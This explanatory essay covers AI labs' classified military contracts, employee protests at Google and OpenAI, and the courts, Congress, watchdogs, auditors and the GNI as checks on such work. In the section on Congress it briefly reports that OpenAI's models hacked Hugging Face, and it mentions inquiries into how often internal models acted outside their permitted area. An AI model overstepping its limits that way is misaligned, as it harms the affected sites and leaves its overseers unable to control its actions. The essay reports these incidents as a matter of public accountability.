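In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone video, and at least 12 resigned. The protest led Google to let the contract expire in March 2019. Google also pledged not to build weapons, or surveillance technology that violated international norms. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* notes that the contract was worth only a few million dollars and that Palantir took it over. The Pentagon's programme continued and grew after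 Google left.

Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote a blog post that cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". By then, Google had won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract.

Employees organised again in February 2026, when about 800 people at Google and 100 at OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits. On 27 April, more than 580 Google employees, over 20 of them directors or vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google could neither see nor stop misuse on a network cut off from its own systems. "Classified workloads are by definition opaque," one organiser said in AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). According to Quartz (2026), the employees also asked Google to disclose its existing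 defence contracts and set up an ethics board that included employees.

Google confirmed the deal the next day. Management told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" worked with the military, and current and former employees told Fortune that they had less leverage than in 2018. The letter had about a seventh as many signatures as the Maven petition, and much more money was at stake. About a third of the signers withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

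Google still had some of its internal checks. In February it dropped out of a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. Reviewers could judge that project because they knew what it was for. They would have much less information for judging a general-purpose model that the Pentagon can use for any lawful purpose.

Some of the critics left. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, had lobbied executives against the deal and written a framework for military contracts. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recalls that senior managers insisted Google would not give in, that nobody evaluated the framework, and that the company then quietly signed. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who worked on cutting the electricity grid's emissions, resigned in October over the military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns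 in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several others who had resigned or were leaving.

Resignations can draw public attention to a contract, but they also remove the people most likely to object to the next one. The company has some control over what they can say after they leave. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that Liguori helped force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff.

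DeepMind's employees in Britain are now trying to influence the company without leaving it. On 12 November two unions asked a government body to order a ballot on union recognition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The result would bind Google. The company says it has acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. The organisers want staff to have the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, and they expect a vote soon, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026).

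A right to refuse military work would protect an employee assigned to a weapons project. It would help less with research that improves Gemini, Google's main model, because the same improvements would reach both hospitals and the Pentagon. Staff who wanted no part in military use might have to refuse most of their work.

### OpenAI's staff and the Pentagon deal

Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff in a memo that he would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). On the afternoon of 27 February he told a company meeting that an agreement with the Pentagon was emerging. According to Fortune (2026), he announced it publicly a few hours later, so most employees had almost no time to object.

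Several OpenAI employees objected to the Pentagon deal afterwards. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote that he didn't think it was worth it. Gold reports in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* that Jasmine Wang, who works on safety, wanted "independent legal counsel" to examine the amended wording. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics hardware work, resigned. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got" (quoted in The American Bazaar, 2026).

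Opinion inside OpenAI was mixed. One employee told CNN that many colleagues accepted the need to support the government but thought the company had rushed the contract. Others were annoyed that observers treated Anthropic as heroic after its own years of defence work. McLaughlin also said he was proud to work somewhere that let people speak their minds.

At another company meeting on 3 March, Altman reportedly told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions* reports him saying that the department would listen to OpenAI's expertise on where its technology was suitable, but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. The quotation comes from an unnamed person, and OpenAI declined to comment. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational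 decisions’* shows that ABC News also had a source for the remark.

Amodei had also accepted that the department makes military decisions, so Altman's statement gave up less than it might seem. But it meant OpenAI's staff could not expect to argue later about a particular operation. Altman said he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

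The staff's criticism may have contributed to the March amendment, but at the same time customers were deleting ChatGPT and outside lawyers were attacking the wording, so it is unclear how much the employees achieved on their own. Some employees had reportedly failed to persuade the company's leaders to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge user, but in a later dispute, apparently about political activity, employees made OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, give way (Lovely, 2026, *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*).

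### What a lab can gain

The best case for close contact is that labs and security agencies each know things the other needs. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's first chief risk officer, makes this argument in CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026). Labs lack classified intelligence about threats and may not understand military principles such as proportionality, which forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. Officials may not understand how a model fails, for example by changing its answers to please the user, and if labs stay away, they have to discover such faults themselves.

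Neuberger recalls that the distrust between the NSA and technology companies took time to overcome. She thinks agencies should ask whether a programme is wise as well as lawful, and should publish enough for an informed citizen to see that the programme respects the Constitution. She credits the "listening tour" that officials made after Google left Project Maven with building trust and producing the Pentagon's first principles for responsible AI, and she wants a permanent version of it.

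Neuberger offers little evidence of how far that trust went, and Google's staff were protesting again a month after she wrote. She also thinks Anthropic overreached by asking for restrictions beyond the law. But a lab could adopt her proposal and keep such restrictions, because its engineers could explain a model's faults to officers whether or not the contract excluded certain uses.

Security agencies could also help a lab protect its models' weights. A foreign intelligence service that copied the weights could run the models without the lab's safeguards. The NSA watches many of the groups that might try this, and could warn a lab which employees or suppliers they were targeting. Outsiders can't easily tell how much such warnings help, because when one works there may be no theft to report.

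Agencies can also provide expert testers, as they did for the nuclear classifier. Labs can also hire people with security experience. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, to its board and chose a former Palantir security chief to run its own security. People with these backgrounds know how determined a state attacker can be. They may also tend to trust agencies where they have friends, so a lab needs colleagues who will question them.

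Secret advice from an agency can be good. In the 1970s outsiders suspected the NSA of weakening DES, an encryption standard that IBM had designed with some help from the agency. Around 1990 academic researchers found that the parts outsiders had distrusted made DES stronger against an attack that was not publicly known when it was designed. Yet the agency had also favoured a shorter key, which made DES easier to break by trying every possible key. Thirty years after DES was designed, RSA's customers trusted the same agency and received a flawed random number generator.

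### Measuring the effect on safety

No published study appears to measure a lab's safety culture before and after it takes on security work. The nearest research is Bowne's *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (2023), which surveyed AI companies about the Pentagon and found that they considered it an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. Bowne also asked whether they trusted it to use AI ethically, but not whether working for it changed how they handled safety problems.

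Labs already hold much of the information that such a study would need.

| Measure | Change that would cause concern | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety problems that staff report to senior leaders | Fewer reports for each model in use | The models have fewer faults |
| Releases that the lab delays for safety reasons | Fewer or shorter delays | Testing starts earlier |
| Safety findings that the lab publishes | Fewer findings, or longer waits before publication | The lab is hiding methods from competitors |
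| Departures of safety staff | A rise compared with other technical staff | Rivals are offering safety researchers more money |

Researchers could compare a lab that took on classified work with one that did not. Looking only at the first lab before and after would mislead, because labs are growing quickly and changing for many reasons. Suppose the first lab published 40 safety findings in the year before its contract and 28 in the year after, while the second went from 40 to 32. The first lab's count fell by 12, but the second's fell by eight without any contract, so researchers could attribute at most about four of the missing findings to the classified work. With so few labs, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

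In 2026, OpenAI and Google took on classified work within a few months of each other while Anthropic was losing its share, which allows a useful comparison. If classified work discourages people from reporting problems, reports should have fallen at OpenAI and Google and perhaps recovered at Anthropic. But Anthropic's staff were also living through a public fight with the government, which may have affected them more than any change in their duties.

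Surveys could measure staff confidence in managers, which the counts leave out. A researcher could ask safety staff anonymously, before the contract begins and again a year later, whether they would expect a manager to act on a serious concern. The surveys should include former employees, since those who lost confidence may have left.

For classified deployments, the lab could publish how many failures its cleared staff recorded and how many they were able to describe to the people who train the model. It could do this without revealing what analysts had asked. If the staff recorded 50 failures and passed on only five, the lab would know that its safety team hadn't learned about most of them.

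## Who outside the lab can check the arrangement

Much of what the public knows about Claude on military networks came out because Anthropic sued and the government had to produce its memos and emails. A lab on good terms with its government customer has no reason to sue, so someone else has to check whether the two are keeping to the limits they announced.

| Overseer | What it can demand | Main obstacle when the work is secret |
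|---|---|---|
| Courts | Evidence from both sides of a lawsuit | Somebody must first show that the work harmed them |
| Congressional committees | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Members cannot ordinarily repeat the secrets they learn |
| Inspectors general | Their agency's records, and documents from its contractors | The President can dismiss them |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Agency records on counter-terrorism | It needs three members to act, and other intelligence work is outside its remit |
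| State attorneys general | Company records, under consumer protection law | Federal law blocks many questions about help to intelligence agencies |
| Auditors | Whatever their contract with the lab provides | The government decides who gets a clearance |
| Investors | Disclosure of risks that matter financially | Secret work may be too small a share of revenue to count |
| Campaigners and journalists | Agency records, under freedom of information law | Agencies can withhold classified and commercial information |

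### Why lawsuits over surveillance usually failed

American courts hear a case only if the person suing has *standing*, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. People under secret surveillance rarely know about it, so they struggle to prove the injury.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702. They regularly spoke to foreigners whom American intelligence might want to monitor. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they lacked standing because the harm they feared was too speculative. For it to happen, the government would have to target their contacts, use Section 702 rather than another power, get the FISA court's approval and succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and the plaintiffs' own conversations would have to be among those intercepted. Some of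 them had paid to travel abroad rather than use the telephone, but the Court said people could not create standing by spending money to avoid such a harm.

The government had assured the justices that defendants could still challenge the law, because it had to notify them when it used such evidence against them. But the Justice Department was not giving them notice, and started only later that year.

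The customers in *Jewel v. NSA* had much better evidence, including Mark Klein's documents about the locked room at AT&T. They sued the government in 2008, after Congress had given the telephone companies immunity. The government invoked the *state secrets privilege*, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. In 2019 the trial judge ruled that the public evidence did not prove the NSA had collected these customers' data, and that he could not examine the question further without exposing secrets. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

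The state secrets privilege has a sensible purpose, since a foreign spy could otherwise sue to find out whether an agency was watching him. But judges often have to trust the government about what is dangerous to disclose. The Supreme Court set out the modern privilege in 1953, in a case brought by the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash. The Air Force refused to show its accident report even to the judge. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about secret equipment.

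In 2015, a federal appeals court in New York ruled for the ACLU that the government's bulk collection of call records went beyond the statute it relied on. The ACLU could prove that its own records had been collected because it was a Verizon customer and Edward Snowden had leaked an order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. Without the leak, the case would probably have failed for lack of proof, as *Clapper v. Amnesty International* did.

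### Suing over a classified deployment

Suppose an intelligence agency uses a lab's model to search purchased data, and the model wrongly links a woman in Ohio to an anonymous account that praises a foreign armed group. Airport officials then stop her every time she flies. She has a visible injury, so she is better placed to sue than the plaintiffs in *Clapper*. But she does not know that a model was involved or which company made it.

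A person affected by the arrangement who learned of it from a leak could sue the lab. The closest precedent is *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), in which five men alleged that a Boeing subsidiary had planned the CIA flights that took them to secret detention and torture. They sued only the company. The government intervened to invoke the state secrets privilege, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed the case by six votes to five, although much of the story was already public. That ruling binds the federal courts in California, where the person would probably have to sue OpenAI or Anthropic.

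If someone sues the lab, it might claim the government contractor defence. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the supplier warned of the dangers it knew about. This defence fits a general-purpose model poorly, since the lab designed most of it for other customers, but the plaintiff would need the classified contract to argue the point.

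A person would have a better chance of challenging surveillance in court if the government prosecuted her, because prosecutors must disclose that they are using evidence from FISA surveillance. It is less clear whether they must disclose the use of data that an agency bought.

Secrecy could also defeat a lawsuit brought by the lab. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two companies building a stealth aircraft argued that they had fallen behind because the government withheld information they needed. The Supreme Court held that when state secrets prevent a court from judging such a defence, the court should leave both sides in the position they were in before the lawsuit. A lab that accused the Pentagon of using its model for forbidden surveillance might get the same result. Its practical remedy would be to end the contract, as OpenAI says it could.

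### Congress and the government's own watchdogs

A memorandum that President Trump issued in June 2026 bans the use of advanced AI for unauthorised or unlawful surveillance of US citizens, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The memorandum also lets the government end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policy. Officials who answer to the President would decide whether an agency had broken the ban, and a supplier that complained too often might worry about losing its contracts.

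Congress is better placed to check, because its intelligence and armed services committees can read classified material, summon officials and refuse to fund a programme. Its members still find it hard to tell the public what they learn. Senator Ron Wyden knew about the bulk collection of telephone records before Snowden's leaks, but in 2011 he could only warn that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act.

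Members of Congress outside the relevant committees have less power. For example, on 10 August 2026 Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security failures, including one in which OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts other developers' models. Both companies replied, but neither released the logs the members wanted. On 2 September, in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions. The questions included how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its permitted area, and whether Anthropic had told any government body about such events. Casar gave both companies until 15 September to reply again.

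The companies may have kept raw logs private because logs can expose unfixed weaknesses. They were also free to refuse, because Republicans controlled the House and a letter from Democratic members lacks the force of a committee subpoena. Casar asked about the companies' own security, and they still withheld much of what he requested. Secrecy law would be a further obstacle for a member who asked about a classified deployment.

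Inspectors general work inside the agencies and can uncover practices that customers wouldn't know to complain about. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that employees of three telephone companies had worked in an FBI office and supplied customers' records on request. Agents made these requests by email, by telephone and on sticky notes, sometimes without legal process. A lab that places engineers beside agency analysts could develop similar habits, and an inspector general might be the only outsider able to find out.

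The President can remove inspectors general, which weakens them as a check. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. The defence secretary can also stop an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, but must give Congress the reasons.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal agency, reviews counter-terrorism programmes. In 2014 it reported that it had found no case in which the bulk collection of telephone records made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation, and Congress ended the programme the next year. In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it with one member and no quorum.

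The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, could examine whether the Pentagon follows the limits in its AI contracts. But the GAO's independence is now in dispute. Trump's nominee to lead it, Eric Ueland, is deputy to the White House budget director, Russell Vought, who has said the GAO "shouldn't exist". According to Bracken (2026), *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*, Ueland promised senators he would be impartial. The Project On Government Oversight's *Former Watchdogs Oppose Comptroller General Nominee Eric Ueland* reports that 21 former inspectors general signed a letter raising concerns about his independence and how he was nominated.

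### States and shareholders

State attorneys general do not answer to the President, and they can demand a company's records when they suspect it of deceiving consumers. If a lab promised to release chats only under a warrant and secretly released them without one, a state could treat the promise as deceptive.

In 2006, New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed telephone companies about the NSA's collection of call records, and the federal government sued to block the subpoenas. In 2008, Congress barred states from investigating or penalising a communications provider for allegedly helping an intelligence agency. If AI labs count as communications providers, as they probably do under Section 702, the law may protect them too. The law would not cover a lab's work for a police department.

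States also have newer laws on AI safety. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the state attorney general can seek penalties. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress adopt similar rules nationally and override state laws. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, warned in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that overriding state laws too early would remove them before the federal system could function.

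Shareholders can press a lab through its board, and securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that matter to their finances. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. But when government work brings in only a few per cent of revenue, a lab can argue that the details would not affect an investor's decision. Investors might also welcome a secret contract, so they may not object even if the lab discloses it.

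### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

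- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including the risk that they help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, or hack systems themselves.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

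The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", and its text leaves room for later laws.

The accord set no deadlines, but the White House announced some on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire its auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. No deadline applies to the audit itself, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a lab could meet every deadline before its auditor had examined anything.

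Each lab picks and pays its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One lab could hire a demanding evaluator while another hired the firm that had helped design its controls. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the auditing industry, adds that without rules, careless auditors can undercut careful ones. Both articles come from people whose firms sell audits and would gain from a requirement to use accredited auditors. Their objection is still sound, because a company that can choose a lenient auditor has an obvious reason to do so.

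Good auditors may also be hard to find. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading labs' industry body, acknowledges that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a single time-limited audit to continuous checks that would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Labelling each audit with its level would at least show readers how thorough it was.

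The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and the published accounts of the accord mention no duty to show it to Congress or the public. Khan identifies a related weakness in OpenAI's proposal for annual audits. The lab would write its public safety reports and decide what to black out, and the auditor would check only whether the lab had followed its own framework. Khan suggests that labs file an unredacted version with a regulator and that somebody outside the lab settle disputes over what to remove. She adds that the government could run the assessments itself, since there are only about five leading labs, and that it might be faster and more independent than private firms. That would work less well for military use, because the government would be assessing its own supplier and its own conduct.

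The accord's list of risks omits government uses because it covers what a model might do rather than what an agency might do with it. An auditor could argue that putting a model on a classified network counts as deployment and is therefore within scope, but would need a clearance and the customer's permission to inspect it. The omission matters because the Pentagon now runs "military-tuned" models, so an auditor could approve the public version of a model while the military used another version that refused far fewer requests.

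The officials supervising the deadlines are also close to the people in government who buy and use AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon against Anthropic's limits, is a vice chair. They may know more than anyone about what the models can do, but they have little reason to ask an auditor to examine their own departments.

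An auditor with no clearance could still check whether the lab records every request from an official to change or withhold a model, who approved the change, and whether the safety team knew. Those records would often be unclassified.

### The Global Network Initiative's assessments

The Global Network Initiative (GNI), founded in 2008, is a better model for checking how companies respond to governments. Its members include companies, human rights groups, investors and academics. The companies promise to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments make demands, and submit to an independent assessment every two to three years, according to the GNI's *Assessment Toolkit*.

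The Global Network Initiative's *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023) describes GNI's fourth round of assessments, which covered 11 companies. Each company chose an assessor from a pool that GNI had accredited, and negotiated the cost itself. The assessors interviewed staff, read internal documents and examined 88 cases. GNI members from outside the companies had suggested the subjects of 68 of these cases. GNI's board, with 12 members from outside the companies and 10 from inside, then voted on whether each company was making a good-faith effort to follow the principles and improving over time.

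The Global Network Initiative's board decided that all 11 companies assessed were making good-faith efforts to implement its principles, with improvement over time, according to *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments*. That test is lenient. The assessment does not judge how a company handled any individual government demand, and reviewing eight cases reveals little about a company that receives tens of thousands of demands a year. The company may help draft the report, and the full version stays confidential unless the board agrees to publish it.

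Secrecy has limited the Global Network Initiative's (GNI) company assessments from the beginning. In the first round, assessors could not see some information at Google, Microsoft and Yahoo because the companies claimed lawyer-client confidentiality or raised other concerns, according to the *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014). The Electronic Frontier Foundation had resigned from GNI in October 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks showed how much the member companies had been unable to tell the foundation.

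An outside assessment can miss classified surveillance, as one did at Yahoo. In July 2016 the Global Network Initiative (2016) announced that Yahoo, along with Facebook, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, complied with its principles. Three months later, Reuters revealed that Yahoo had scanned its users' email under a classified directive. The assessors presumably didn't know about the directive, since even Yahoo's head of security had not known. The finding of good faith may have been fair to most of Yahoo's staff, but users learned nothing from it about the largest known search of their messages.

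Google, Meta and Microsoft all build AI models and were among the 11 companies in the Global Network Initiative's (GNI's) fourth round of assessments. OpenAI and Anthropic were not, and GNI does not appear to have published an assessment of either. If either joined now, it would first assess itself after a year, according to GNI's *Assessment FAQ*, and independent results would take longer. GNI is already studying AI, and Abdalla mentions a forthcoming report on how governments and others use legal process to obtain data from AI companies.

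The labs' new auditors could adopt two of GNI's rules now. The first would let outsiders suggest cases for review and require the auditor to explain any it left out. The second would require the auditor to state whether the company had supplied enough information, which could warn readers if a favourable report was based on incomplete information.

### Proposals for stronger checks

A demanding reform would require Congress to vote before an agency could put AI to a major new use, much as the Senate confirms a general or a cabinet secretary. Officials would have to explain the plan, and a lab could decline any use that legislators had not approved, without claiming a veto for itself. But the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot give one chamber the power to cancel executive decisions, so a Senate vote on an ordinary contract would probably be invalid. Both chambers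 could instead withhold money for certain uses until they passed a law permitting them.

Congress would also have to define a major use. If every new model needed a vote, the military would wait months for software that was out of date by the time it was approved. A rule that required votes on particular tasks would last longer. It could cover searching bulk data about Americans or selecting people as targets, though agencies might then describe such work as something else. A weaker version would follow the process for arms sales, in which the government notifies Congress and waits, usually for up to 30 days, before going ahead. Congress can pass a resolution to block a sale, but the President can veto it, and it appears that no such resolution has ever stopped a sale.

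Labs could publish more numbers without any new law. A useful report would include the number of referrals by country and type of threat, and how many led the police to a credible danger. It would also include how many times officials asked the lab to block content, delay a model or exclude a customer, and how often the lab agreed. Officials might respond by phoning or hinting instead of writing, so the lab would have to log conversations as well as letters. Some counts would be small enough to identify a case. The lab could delay those figures or combine them with others, as companies already do when they report national security demands in bands.

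Publishing the limits in government contracts would be even easier. The full clauses would answer questions that OpenAI's extracts leave open, such as whether its assurance about the NSA is binding. One can fairly object to revealing restrictions on weapons, because an enemy could plan around them, but an enemy would gain very little from seeing a promise not to track Americans. Interpretation is the harder problem, because the government's lawyers could give "intentionally" an unexpected meaning, as they once did with "relevant". Congress could therefore require the department to publish its main legal interpretations along with the clauses. In 2015 it similarly required the government to release significant opinions of the FISA court, with redactions where necessary.

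Secrecy could also expire by default. Under a 2009 executive order, officials who could not name an earlier date for declassifying something normally had to choose ten years, or up to 25 for sensitive material. Ten years is several generations of AI models, and the people responsible may have left by then. Congress could set a two-year limit on how long an agency can hide that a lab supplied a particular kind of service, while letting agencies protect targets and methods for longer. It could also require a judge's approval to extend a gag order on a lab. Agencies would ask for many extensions, and judges who heard only the government's side might grant most of them. The FISA court can already appoint outside lawyers with clearances to argue against the government in important cases, and a judge considering an extension could do the same.
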